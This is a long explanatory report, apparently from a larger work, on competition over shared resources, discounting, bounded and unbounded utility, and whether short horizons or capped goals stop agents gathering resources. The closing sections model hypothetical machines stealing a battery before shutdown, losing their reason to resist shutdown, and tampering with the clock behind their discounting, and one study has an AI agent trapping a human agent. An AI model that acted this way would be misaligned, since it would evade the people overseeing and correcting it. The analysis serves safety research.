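Agents that want different things but draw on the same energy cannot all get what they want. One agent can take what another saves, so each has less reason to save than it would alone. How much this matters depends largely on whether an agent can keep what it saves.

### A shared stock that cannot grow

Economists usually study the problem with a game from *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980), in which two countries fish the same waters. In the simplest version, the fish stock doesn't grow back.

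Suppose n bolt machines share one store of energy. Each values only the bolts it makes itself, with logarithmic utility at each step and no deadline. In an equilibrium, no machine could do better by changing its own policy alone. If every machine uses a share h of the stock at each step, h follows from the earlier result about leaks (this derivation was worked out here):

1. To any one machine, the others act as a leak, because they take a fixed share of whatever it leaves.
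2. With logarithmic utility, a steady leak doesn't change the share a lone machine uses. Each machine therefore uses 1 − γ of what the others leave it.
3. The others leave 1 − (n − 1)h of the stock, so h = (1 − γ)(1 − (n − 1)h).

Solving for h gives each machine's share per step:

h = (1 − γ)/(n(1 − γ) + γ).

*Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand* (Masoudi and Santugini, 2014) gives the same share for two agents, and *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Alderborn and Marín-Solano, 2025) gives it for any number. The table, calculated from the formula, shows how much of the remaining stock the machines together use at each step.

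| Machines | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, planning jointly | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 2, competing | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| 10, competing | 91% | 53% | 9% |
| 100, competing | 99% | 92% | 50% |

Patience slows use in every row, but it raises the ratio of use under competition to use under joint planning. Two competing machines use 1.33 times as much as they would under joint planning at γ = 0.5, and 1.82 times as much at γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 1, the ratio approaches the number of machines.

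Competition between two machines harms each as much as losing 11% of the starting stock would at γ = 0.5, and 23% at γ = 0.9. With ten machines at γ = 0.9, it harms each as much as losing 98% of the stock would (calculated for this report).

If the machines differ in patience, the less patient one gets more. Mitra and Sorger prove this for two agents with the same utility function, and remark that patience is not a virtue here. Suppose two machines with logarithmic utility share a stock, one with γ = 0.5 and the other with γ = 0.9. At each step, the impatient machine takes 47% of what remains and the patient one takes 5%. The patient machine ends up with a tenth of the total (calculated here).

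An agent that expects to need more later is also at a disadvantage. In Masoudi and Santugini's model, an agent whose demand is about to grow uses less now, and its rival responds by using more. If two machines both have γ = 0.9 and one will value its bolts twice as highly from the next step on, that machine cuts its share from 9.1% to 4.8%, and the other raises its share from 9.1% to 9.5% (calculated here).

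Competition can also give undiscounted agents a best plan, which an undiscounted agent lacks when alone. By Mitra and Sorger's formulas, three undiscounted machines with square-root rewards have an equilibrium in which each takes a quarter of the shared stock at every step. Saving for the distant future is no longer attractive because rivals will take half of whatever is left at the next step.

A deadline makes agents use the resource even faster. If two machines with γ = 0.9 have ten steps and will split whatever remains at the last one, they use 27% of the stock at the first step, compared with 15% under joint planning (calculated here). Nowak (2006) proves in *A note on an equilibrium in the great fish war game* that, for Levhari and Mirman's game, policies with a deadline approach the policy without one as the deadline moves further away.

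### Agreements to use less

All the agents would gain from planning jointly, but each may gain more by staying out of the agreement while the others limit their use. In Alderborn and Marín-Solano's model, an agent outside an agreement takes as much as all the members together. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. With a constant discount factor and simultaneous choices, no agreement among more than two agents is stable.

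For a stock that cannot grow, their formulas imply that an agreement among all n agents is stable only if

n ≤ (2 − γ)^(1/(1 − γ)).

The right-hand side is 2.25 at γ = 0.5 and 2.59 at γ = 0.9. It never exceeds 2.72, however patient the agents are, so three is always too many (this report's own calculation).

Present bias can help agents sustain cooperation. Alderborn and Marín-Solano give all later rewards an extra weight β below 1, as in the quasi-hyperbolic discounting described earlier. In one of their examples with a regrowing stock, an agreement among all five agents is stable if β lies between about 0.01 and 0.5. Biased agents use up the stock as impatient agents would, so one agent leaving the agreement does more damage to the future, which they still care about because they weigh future years against each other as patient agents would. When the discounting and regrowth parameters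 multiply to 0.9, one departure cuts the stock left after each step by 9% if β is 1 (no present bias) and by 34% if β is 0.1 (calculated here).

These agreements contain no punishments. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) finds that threats can make everyone better off in the fish war, although repeated or severe defections limit what cooperation can achieve. Suppose two machines follow the joint plan for a stock that cannot grow, and both switch permanently to competitive use if either takes too much. If γ is at least 0.5, neither gains by taking too much (calculated for this report). The threat is stronger for ten machines at γ = 0.9, because competition among ten is much worse than between two.

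### Cooperation with a known last round

A threat works only if there is a later step at which to carry it out. The repeated prisoner's dilemma isolates this problem by leaving out the shrinking stock. In each round, each of two machines either holds back or grabs. If both hold back, each makes 3 bolts, and if both grab, each makes 1. If only one grabs, it makes 5 and the other makes none.

In a single round, each machine does better by grabbing, whatever the other does. Suppose both know there will be exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so both grab. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so both grab in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each ends with 100 bolts instead of 300. Patience doesn't help, because the argument holds at every discount factor.

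If there is no known end, each machine can hold back until the other grabs, and then grab forever. Holding back is worth 3/(1 − γ), and grabbing now is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Holding back is at least as good if

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

If a lone grab yielded 10 bolts instead of 5, the minimum γ for cooperation would be 7/9, or about 0.78. A chance that play will end has the same effect as lowering γ. With a 1% chance of stopping after each round, the game lasts 100 rounds on average, and the machines can cooperate in the 5-bolt case if γ is at least 0.505. They may still not cooperate, because grabbing in every round is an equilibrium at any γ.

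In a finite universe, the number of rounds has an upper limit, even if nobody knows when play will stop. If the machines know the last possible round, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on, both will grab what they can in that round if they reach it. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation therefore fails from the start, however unlikely the machines are to reach the last round.

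The unraveling depends on a single round having only one equilibrium. The economists Benoit and Krishna showed in 1985 that cooperation can survive a known end if a single round has several equilibria that the players value differently. For example, suppose each machine can also barricade itself, which uses up 2 bolts. A machine that doesn't barricade itself when the other does loses 3. Both grabbing is still an equilibrium, and both barricading is now another.

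With two rounds to play, the machines can hold back in the first round but not in the second, when they grab if neither has cheated and barricade if either has. Cheating gains a machine 2 bolts now and loses it 3 in the next round, so both hold back in the first round if the discount factor γ is at least 2/3 (worked out here).

Doubt about the other player can have a similar effect. In 1982 Kreps and colleagues studied players who think there is a small chance that the other cooperates in the first round and afterwards always copies its opponent's previous move. They proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the game. Ordinary players have reason to act like copiers until near the end, because the first to defect reveals that it is not a copier.

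Even a small chance that the other machine is a copier can be enough to make holding back worthwhile if the game is long. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is a copier and a 99% chance that it will grab every time. Holding back until the other grabs does better on average than grabbing throughout if the game has at least 52 undiscounted rounds (calculated for this report). A long game of known length can therefore support a good deal of cooperation, provided the machines are not quite certain of each other's strategies.

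### When patient agents end up owning everything

When the machines shared one stock of energy, the impatient machine took nine-tenths of it. When ownership is secure, the patient end up with more instead. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient people in an economy would eventually own all its capital, and Becker (1980) proved this for a model economy in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

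The most patient households keep saving as long as the return on capital exceeds their discount rate. Their saving drives the return down until it equals that rate. For everyone else, the return is then too low to make saving worthwhile, so they run down their capital and live on their wages.

If two machines with discount rates of 1% and 5% own solar collectors in the same economy, and yields fall as the best sites fill up, the total settles at 450 units and the return at 1%. With logarithmic utility, the impatient machine then cuts its spending by 4% a year, which halves it about every 17 years (calculated here). Because the machine has no wages to fall back on, its spending keeps shrinking towards zero.

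The result assumes that households live forever or care fully about their descendants, cannot borrow against future wages, and ignore their own effect on the return on capital. Dropping the last assumption is enough to overturn the result. Pichler and Sorger (2009), in *Wealth distribution and aggregate time-preference*, find that less patient households keep some wealth when households know they influence prices. A large owner has reason to save less, because more capital lowers the return on everything it already owns.

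Newcomers can also change the outcome. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy that people keep entering with no capital. In some cases the most patient people still own everything, but in others less patient people own some of it too. A tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

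The agents who own capital aren't always those who use it best. According to *Time preference and productivity* (2026), strict limits on borrowing can leave production to a single agent who isn't the most productive.

The assumption of secure ownership matters most for agents with very long plans. An impatient agent would sell a claim on distant energy for little. If it discounts at 5% a year and a patient agent discounts at 1%, a unit of energy due in 100 years is worth 55 times as much to the patient agent (calculated here). But the patient agent gains nothing from buying the claim if a third party can take the energy first.

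### Racing for unclaimed stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, models a setting where nobody can enforce such claims. Colonists spread between stars in small craft called seeds, and each unsettled star goes to whoever lands first. Colonists differ in what they value. After enough generations, those at the frontier are the descendants of whoever moved outward fastest, whatever the first colonists wanted.

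At this frontier, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives, on average, to found another colony. If more survived, some colonists could accept greater losses in exchange for speed, pull ahead and become the new frontier. Competition therefore turns any surplus a star provides into faster travel. It also strongly favors durable seeds. If the risk per light year is constant, a million seeds found as many colonies, on average, as a trillion that are half as tough.

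The competition selects for an unusual time preference. Hanson finds that colonists have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep pace with the frontier, but discount returns that fall behind it. If the frontier moves at half the speed of light, landing two years later is no disadvantage if the colonists land one light year further out (calculated for this report). Colonists also wait to launch until growth at home starts to slow, much as the bolt machine reinvests before it produces.

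A region the frontier has passed may still contain a lot of energy, because slow projects, such as collecting most of a star's light, don't yield returns fast enough for colonists in a race. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. He acknowledges that slower colonists with other preferences might come later and use what remains. His model mostly leaves out this possibility and assumes that technology has stopped improving.

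Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that selection needs many generations. Hanson's colonists make many short trips, but probes sent directly to distant galaxies would take few steps, so the first colonists' goals could last much longer.

Sandberg then considers two groups leaving the same place. If each can see the other's plans, the group with more resources takes everything, because it can send an equally heavy but faster probe to every target its rival chooses. He assumes that nobody can profit by seizing a settled place, since the owner could destroy the resources there first.

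Rivals racing to distant targets have reason to improve their technology before launching, because on the longest journeys a tiny gain in speed makes up for a year's delay. Over ten light years, by contrast, a probe that could leave now at 50% of light speed would have to reach about 52.6% to make up for waiting a year (calculated from Sandberg's formula). The weaker group may prefer to launch early and in secret, because it would lose an open race once both sides had fully developed their technology.

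Hanson (2008) says that our descendants' behaviour on such a frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Property rights in unsettled stars would be one form of coordination, and would favour the patient owners described in Ramsey's conjecture over the fastest travellers. But it is hard to see who could enforce these rights once probes are travelling at close to the speed of light.

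### Two agents in a maze

Agents can also hinder each other without using up any resources. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) places two agents in a maze of 31 cells and calculates each one's POWER, its average ability to achieve randomly chosen goals, for every pair of positions. One agent, representing a human, learned first. The other, representing a powerful AI, then learned its best responses to the first agent's fixed policies. The two agents' rewards were statistically unrelated.

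Harris and Suo measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across positions. A correlation of −1 would mean that positions better for one agent were always worse for the other. They ran the experiment once with agents that could occupy the same cell and once with agents that could block each other.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
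| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made short-sighted agents' interests less opposed, because both lost a possible move when they stood next to each other. In one pair of positions, the human agent is in the same place and the AI agent is either beside it in a corridor or further away at a junction. When the agents could share a cell, the human agent had more POWER with the AI agent in the corridor, where the AI agent had fewer moves, than with it at the junction (0.680 against 0.653). When they could block each other, the human agent had slightly more POWER with the AI agent at the junction (0.651 against 0.640).

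For far-sighted agents, blocking made the conflict worse. The AI agent had the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo say the effect appeared quite suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9. They give no data for this and describe their results as examples rather than a systematic study.

The negative correlations found without blocking depend on how the experiment defines goals. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so one agent's move changes what the other can earn. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and they could share cells, neither would affect the other, and the correlation over all pairs of positions would be exactly zero (worked out here). The corridor trap doesn't depend on this definition of goals, because an agent rewarded only for its own position would still lose options if another agent shut it in.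 With such rewards, though, the other agent would gain nothing from shutting it in unless both wanted the same cells.

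## Utility without an upper limit

A machine that values every bolt equally has unbounded utility, meaning that however good an outcome is, some other outcome would be twice as good. Such an agent may give up a sure gain for a tiny chance of a vast one, and in some cases it can't compare its options at all. A bounded utility function has an upper limit. Even if an agent's goal has no such limit, discounting or the limits of the universe may impose one.

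### How discounting can set a ceiling

If the reward at each step is at most r, the discounted total is at most

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ).

If a machine can make at most one bolt per step, its discounted total can't exceed 10 bolts at γ = 0.9 or 100 at γ = 0.99, however long it runs. At γ = 0.9, it would never give up one bolt now for a less than 10% chance of anything else, because nothing is worth more than 10 bolts to it.

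This ceiling depends on the limit r as well as on γ. If rewards can keep growing, discounting alone may not keep total utility finite, as a famous gamble shows.

### The St. Petersburg paradox

In the St. Petersburg gamble, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ bolts. The chance of this is 2⁻ⁿ, so each value of n adds one bolt to the expected winnings, and the total is infinite. A machine that values every bolt equally should therefore pay any finite price to play. Yet half the time it would win only 2 bolts, and its chance of winning 128 or more is one in 64.

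If the machine receives the prize at step n, when a bolt has weight γⁿ, the gamble is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is 9 at γ = 0.9. But if the prizes are 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, the nth flip adds (2γ)ⁿ, and the sum is infinite unless γ is below 1/2. For any γ above zero, prizes that grow by a factor of 2/γ or more at each step make the sum infinite (worked out here).

A finite universe solves the problem by limiting the prize. If the prize cannot exceed 2¹⁰⁰ bolts, the first 100 flips still add one bolt each to the expected prize. The remaining possibility, 100 tails in a row, has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and yields the maximum, which adds one more bolt and brings the expected prize to 101 bolts.

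Doubling the limit adds only one bolt to the gamble's expected value. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, put the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings at about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms. If the largest possible prize were that mass in one-gram bolts, the gamble would be worth about 152 bolts (calculated for this report). The limit gives the gamble a finite value but doesn't make the machine cautious. The machine would still stake 100 bolts on the gamble, even though it returns less than that 63 times out of 64.

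### Does physics limit value?

Sandberg and Manheim argue that physics sets an upper limit on the value any decision can create. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Space: as explained earlier, an agent can reach only a finite amount of matter.
2. Time: matter eventually decays and black holes evaporate. After some point, nothing done now makes any difference.
3. Information: a finite region with finite energy can store only so much information. By one estimate, the reachable universe could hold about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits.
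4. Minds: values depend either on the physical state of the world or on what physical brains can conceive, so they can distinguish only finitely many outcomes.
5. Choice: value matters to decisions only through comparisons. Among finitely many outcomes, the best is a finite number of steps above the worst.

A ranking doesn't say how large the steps are, and someone might insist that one good is infinitely better than another. Sandberg and Manheim reply that large finite numbers can represent this preference if the supply of each good is limited. Suppose there are three goods and at most ten units of each. Weights of 1, 11 and 121 ensure that one unit of a better good always outweighs every unit of the worse ones. (Their own formula would give the best good a weight of 101, which is too low, because ten units of the second good score 110.)

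These weights work only for choices between outcomes that are sure to happen. With them, a sure unit of the second good is worth 11 and a 5% chance of the best good is worth about 6, so the sure unit is the better choice. Someone who considered the best good infinitely better than the second would take the 5% chance.

Sandberg and Manheim therefore also need a lower limit on probabilities. They argue that if an outcome is so unlikely that no possible evidence could convince an agent it had happened, its probability is meaningless for decisions. Evidence is physical, so its strength is limited. They set the lower limit at one divided by the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, which is roughly e raised to the power 10¹²³. This keeps value finite but hardly restrains an agent, since even a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ is far above the limit.

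### What if physics is wrong?

The argument depends on current physics being broadly right. An agent that gives any probability to a universe without limits may again have infinite expected utility, as Sandberg and Manheim admit in their conclusion. The possibility of a larger finite universe can cause a similar problem. Suppose the machine assigns a 99% probability to the largest St. Petersburg prize being 2^100 bolts and a 1% probability to its being 2^1,000,000. The gamble's expected value rises from 101 bolts to about 10,100 (calculated here), and nearly all of that comes from the 1% case.

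Sandberg and Manheim first answer that new theories usually refine old ones, and that past revolutions in physics have tended to add limits. Endless growth would require several independent findings to be wrong, including the accelerating expansion of the universe and the eventual decay of matter. This makes unlimited growth less probable, but the problem remains as long as the probability is above zero.

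Their second answer is that an agent need not be neutral about this risk. One common argument for maximising expected value is that gains and losses average out over many gambles. Another is that traders can profit by hedging risks. Neither argument applies to uncertainty about which physical laws hold, because the question has only one answer and nobody can hedge the risk.

The second answer is stronger, but it gives up part of expected utility theory. The standard axioms apply to any single choice, even one that is never repeated. An agent that satisfies them has to treat doubt about physics like any other uncertainty, so physics gives it a ceiling on utility only if it is certain of the physics.

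An agent that discounts future rewards needs less certainty about cosmology. Even without accelerating expansion, the speed of light prevents the volume an agent can reach from growing faster than the cube of time. If the reward at step t is at most t³, the discounted total at γ = 0.9 is at most about 49,000 (calculated here). Any other γ below 1 also gives a finite ceiling. The agent must still be certain that the speed limit holds and that a given volume can yield only a limited amount of reward.

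### Worlds that already contain infinite value

The universe as a whole may be infinite even if the reachable part is finite. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) considers this likely on current evidence and points out that such a universe would probably contain infinitely many happy and unhappy people. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total doesn't change the total. If people should maximise the total value of the world, all their actions would then rank equally, even causing a famine and preventing one. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis". A machine whose goal is to maximise the number of bolts in the whole universe has the same problem if infinitely many already exist.

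Sandberg and Manheim reply that an agent should count only the difference its decision makes, which is finite if the region it can affect is finite. Bostrom lists a causal approach and discounting as possible repairs, and also discusses a rule that compares worlds place by place. Suppose one world has a value of 2 in each of infinitely many places, and another has 3 in one place and 1 in all the others. The first has the higher total over any finite set of three or more places, so the rule ranks it higher.

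The rule gives no answer when each of two worlds is better than the other in infinitely many places, as with 3, 2, 3, 2, … and 4, 0, 4, 0, …. If these are successive days, discounting ranks the first sequence higher when the discount factor γ is above 1/2 and the second higher when γ is below it (worked out here). Discounting can therefore rank the two worlds, but the ranking depends on how impatient the agent is.

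### Pascal's mugging

A finite promise can be as troublesome as an infinite one. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stranger can always promise more. If the bolt machine thinks there is a one in 10²⁰ chance that a promise of 10³⁰ bolts will be kept, the promise has an expected value of 10¹⁰ bolts, and the machine hands over its energy.

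A natural defence is for the machine to assign a lower probability to larger promises. This works if the probability falls faster than the promise grows. But it takes little extra information to describe a much larger number. Changing 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ takes one more digit and makes the promise 10⁹⁰⁰ times larger, so dividing the probability by 100 for each extra digit would not offset the growth.

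The mathematician de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that this defence fails for a broad class of agents. His agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could describe and that fits the evidence so far. Some computable rule sets a minimum for each of these probabilities. The agent's utility function is also computable, and it has no limit. The proof has four steps:

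1. List all possible programs. For each n, take the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. These maxima exceed any given computable function infinitely often.
2. For each program that sets such a maximum, there is an environment that fits the evidence and has a utility at least that large, whether positive or negative.
3. The minimum probability of each environment is computable. The size of the utility is therefore at least 1 divided by the environment's probability in infinitely many cases.
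4. In each of those cases, probability times utility is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't settle on a finite value.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that choose policies and whose utility depends on what they perceive. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. An agent whose utility has no upper limit therefore can't use expected utility to decide whether to hand over its energy.

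De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid the problem: a utility function that depends on something other than perceptions, one that no program can compute, a smaller set of hypotheses, or bounded utility, which he calls perhaps the simplest. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is itself bounded, so it also works. Knowledge of physics helps only if the agent gives zero probability to every environment that violates physical limits, which amounts to using a smaller set of hypotheses.

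### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that theories other than expected utility theory face a similar choice. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1%, which seems a good bargain. After 50,000 trades, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but with a probability of less than one in 10²¹.

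Any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless if, for any sure gain and any chance above zero, however small, some finite prize at that chance is better than the sure gain.
- It is timid if a tiny drop in the chance of a prize sometimes outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.
- It is non-transitive if it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

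If a theory isn't timid, a chain of improvements can lead from any sure gain to an arbitrarily small chance of a larger one. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the end of the chain above the beginning, which makes it reckless. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

For example, an agent whose utility from x years is x/(x + 1,000), which never reaches 1, stops after six trades, with a 99.4% chance of a million years. An agent that values every year equally accepts all 50,000 trades. If that second agent is certain that nobody can live more than 10⁸⁰ years, however, it stops after 80 trades with a 92% chance of success (both calculated for this report). The limit protects it from the devil's chain, but it would still accept other long shots, such as giving up a sure year for one chance in 10⁷⁹ of living 10⁸⁰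 years.

### The costs of being timid

Beckstead and Thomas give several reasons to doubt timid theories. One involves a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory may rank this at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Changing the raffle so that a win saves ten times as many lives in 99% of cases, and one fewer in the other 1%, looks like a clear improvement. After 1,000 such changes to the same cases, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each change is an improvement, the final raffle is better than the first, so the timid ranking must be wrong.

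Timid agents can also make strange bets on unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was terrible and that someone falsified the records. If the past was good, total value is already near its ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A timid agent may therefore prefer an action that helps a few people if the records are false to one that helps everyone alive if they are accurate.

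Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, is more plausible than the alternatives. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Most people find it absurd to choose the research, but Wilkinson distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million.

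One of Wilkinson's arguments is that if one gamble is better than another, it should remain better when every value in both is multiplied by the same number. The agent with utility x/(x + 1,000) breaks this rule. It prefers a 10% chance of 20 bolts to one sure bolt, but prefers 1,000 sure bolts to a 10% chance of 20,000 (calculated here). Wilkinson shows that a theory can reject fanaticism and keep the rule only by being extremely sensitive to probability. There would have to be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than any prize at the higher one, however small.

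Another argument concerns events the agent can't affect. Suppose the same agent can choose between 100 bolts for certain and a 12% chance of 1,000. If no other bolts exist, it takes the certain 100. If a million bolts already exist in a distant galaxy, this report calculates that it gambles, because its utility function is almost a straight line over a change that is small relative to the total. Wilkinson objects that, for the same reason, a moral choice made today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt.

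These arguments are most convincing for moral value, where another life seems to matter just as much no matter how many already exist. Wilkinson accepts that they don't apply to dollars or apples, which can be worth less the more someone has. A machine whose final goal gives each extra bolt less utility isn't making a mistake about how good bolts are. For such a machine, basing choices on distant bolts is odd but not inconsistent. Its designers might still mind, since its behaviour would depend on its beliefs about places it will never reach.

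### The case against unbounded preferences

Reckless theories have trouble with the seemingly obvious principle that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. The St. Petersburg gamble is better than each of its own possible outcomes, since all of them are finite, but it can't be better than itself. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory allows a gamble like this. Such a theory must violate either this principle or an even more basic one, that an option whose outcome is sure to be at least as good as another's is at least as good overall.

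*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) shows how an agent whose utility has no upper limit can lose money. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a St. Petersburg ticket, which is worth more to her than any finite sum. Another owner offers her a ticket for a separate game plus $100 in exchange for it. The tickets are equally good, so she spends $50 on travel to make the trade. On arrival, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. She now prefers her own ticket and goes home. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won, so she was certain to lose $50.

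A known limit on prizes removes the certain loss. If no ticket can pay more than $2¹⁰⁰⁰, each has an expected value of $1,001 before the flips. Lin would go through with the trade only if the other ticket had won at least $1,024, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening (calculated here). She would usually waste the $50, but the rare large wins would more than make up for it.

Lin violates a version of the sure-thing principle, which says that if an agent would prefer one option whatever the answer to some question, it should prefer that option now. The usual version covers questions with finitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs extend it to questions with infinitely many, and argue that anyone persuaded by the usual arguments for the finite version should also accept the infinite one. The infinite version rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice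 as good as the last, measured from a fixed baseline.

Russell and Isaacs's principle does not quite require bounded utility, because it allows one good to be infinitely better than another. They describe someone who prefers any chance of visiting an aquarium, however small, to a certain visit to the park, and whose preferences satisfy the principle. An agent could therefore satisfy it and still give up everything else for a tiny chance of the one thing it values most.

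Russell and Isaacs express doubts about their conclusion. They discuss Methuselah, who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem reasonable to them, but their principle rules out such preferences. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) had already allowed unbounded utility within the standard axioms. It replaced the usual restriction to bounded utility with a condition that lets the theory handle any distribution with a finite average. The St. Petersburg gamble has no finite average, so unbounded utility may be coherent for an agent that never faces such gambles.

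Other replies reject the demand for a complete ranking. According to *Summary*, a digest of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that fanatical choices should not be banned, but not that they are required. He thinks sceptics should prefer a middle position on which preferences are incomplete and neither choice is compulsory. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) goes further, arguing that people can set decision theory aside without being irrational when it leads to paradox. This is harder for a machine that selects every action by calculating expected utility, because it would need a second rule for choosing and a way to decide when to switch to it.

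### A sure local gain or a chance of vast resources

Suppose the bolt machine can either use its local energy to make 1,000 bolts for certain, or spend all of that energy on a probe with a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of securing enough resources for 10⁴⁰ bolts. The table, calculated for this report, shows what it does under different assumptions.

| How the machine values x bolts | Choice | What would reverse the choice |
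|---|---|---|
| Equally, with no limit | Probe | A prize below 10¹⁸ bolts |
| Equally, but certain that at most 10⁴⁵ bolts are possible | Probe | A chance below one in 10⁴², whatever the promise |
| Equally, discounted at 0.1% a year, with the prize 100,000 years away | Sure gain | A prize above 3 × 10⁶¹ bolts |
| Bounded: x/(x + 1,000) | Sure gain | A chance above one in two |
| Bounded: x/(x + 10²⁰) | Probe | A chance below one in 10¹⁷ |
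| Equally, but ignoring chances below one in 10¹⁰ | Sure gain | A chance just above one in 10¹⁰ |

The two bounded machines make different choices because 1,000 bolts bring the first halfway to its ceiling but the second only a small part of the way. A bounded agent rejects every gamble whose chance of success is below the utility of the sure gain divided by the ceiling. If the ceiling is high enough, it accepts most of the long shots that an unbounded agent would.

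Ignoring small chances protects the machine only below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if the threshold is 0.00001, the machine will still give up any sure gain for a large enough prize at a chance of 0.000011. The choice also depends on how the machine groups outcomes. If it counts every possible route of the probe as a separate outcome, it could ignore them all, even if the probe was likely to succeed. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version that compares the threshold with the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome.

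A machine with non-transitive preferences might refuse the probe if someone offered it directly but accept it through a series of small trades. Since it prefers the sure gain to the probe, it could then trade back and start again, like Omohundro's traveller. On Tarsney's middle position, the machine may choose either the probe or the sure gain, so its preferences alone don't predict what it will do.

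De Blanc's agent can't be sure of the local gain. If it gives some probability to every computable environment, it has to consider environments in which making 1,000 bolts at home leads to a vast reward or a vast loss. With no limit on utility in either direction, both options have undefined expected utilities, and changing the probe's odds of success doesn't help the agent choose.

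## Whether short horizons or bounded goals stop an agent gathering resources

A designer who wants to keep an agent from gathering too many resources could give it a short horizon or cap its utility. A short horizon rules out slow investments, but the agent could still seize resources quickly. A cap makes an agent turn down risky gains, though the agent may still take safe ones.

### What a short horizon rules out

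Building collectors yields a net gain only if the time remaining exceeds 1/*a*, where *a* is the growth rate of resources. A one-year deadline therefore stops a machine from building collectors that take two years to gather the energy used to build them. The table, calculated for this report without discounting, shows what happens when a machine that starts with one unit of collectors gets faster but the deadline stays at one year.

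| Time for collectors to repay their energy | Units of collectors when building stops |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 (builds nothing) |
| 6 months | 2.7 |
| 1 month | 60,000 |
| 1 week | 1.4 × 10²² |

If each unit weighed a kilogram, the last figure would be about a fifth of the Moon's mass. If growth is fast enough, no fixed deadline or discount rate will stop an agent from gathering resources.

A deadline sets a firm limit on how far an agent can reach. No probe can get to the nearest star in less than four years, so a machine with a one-year horizon has no reason to launch one. But light crosses the Earth in about a twentieth of a second, so this limit does little to protect people.

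A short horizon can even encourage theft. Suppose the machine makes one bolt per step and has a single chance to steal a battery, which would let it make five extra bolts in that step, but people would shut it down before the next one. Stealing yields six bolts in total, so the machine steals if it has fewer than six steps left or if its discount factor γ is below 5/6. If the chance to steal lasts, a machine with any fixed deadline steals at its final step, when it has no later production to lose, while a machine with no deadline and a γ above 5/6 never steals (worked out here). Short horizons weaken an agent's reason to resist shutdown, as in Saklakov's model, but they also make the threat of shutdown less of a deterrent.

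An agent might also tamper with whatever measures its time. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon considers a machine that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape lasting several seconds. If its discounting depends on a clock, it has reason to hack the clock. By freezing the clock, it could effectively stop discounting later rewards. Preventing this is an ordinary engineering problem. Salamon also suggests a more fanciful case, in which designers give the machine a more robust notion of time and it might then spend all its effort trying to invent a time machine.

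### Agents confined to episodes

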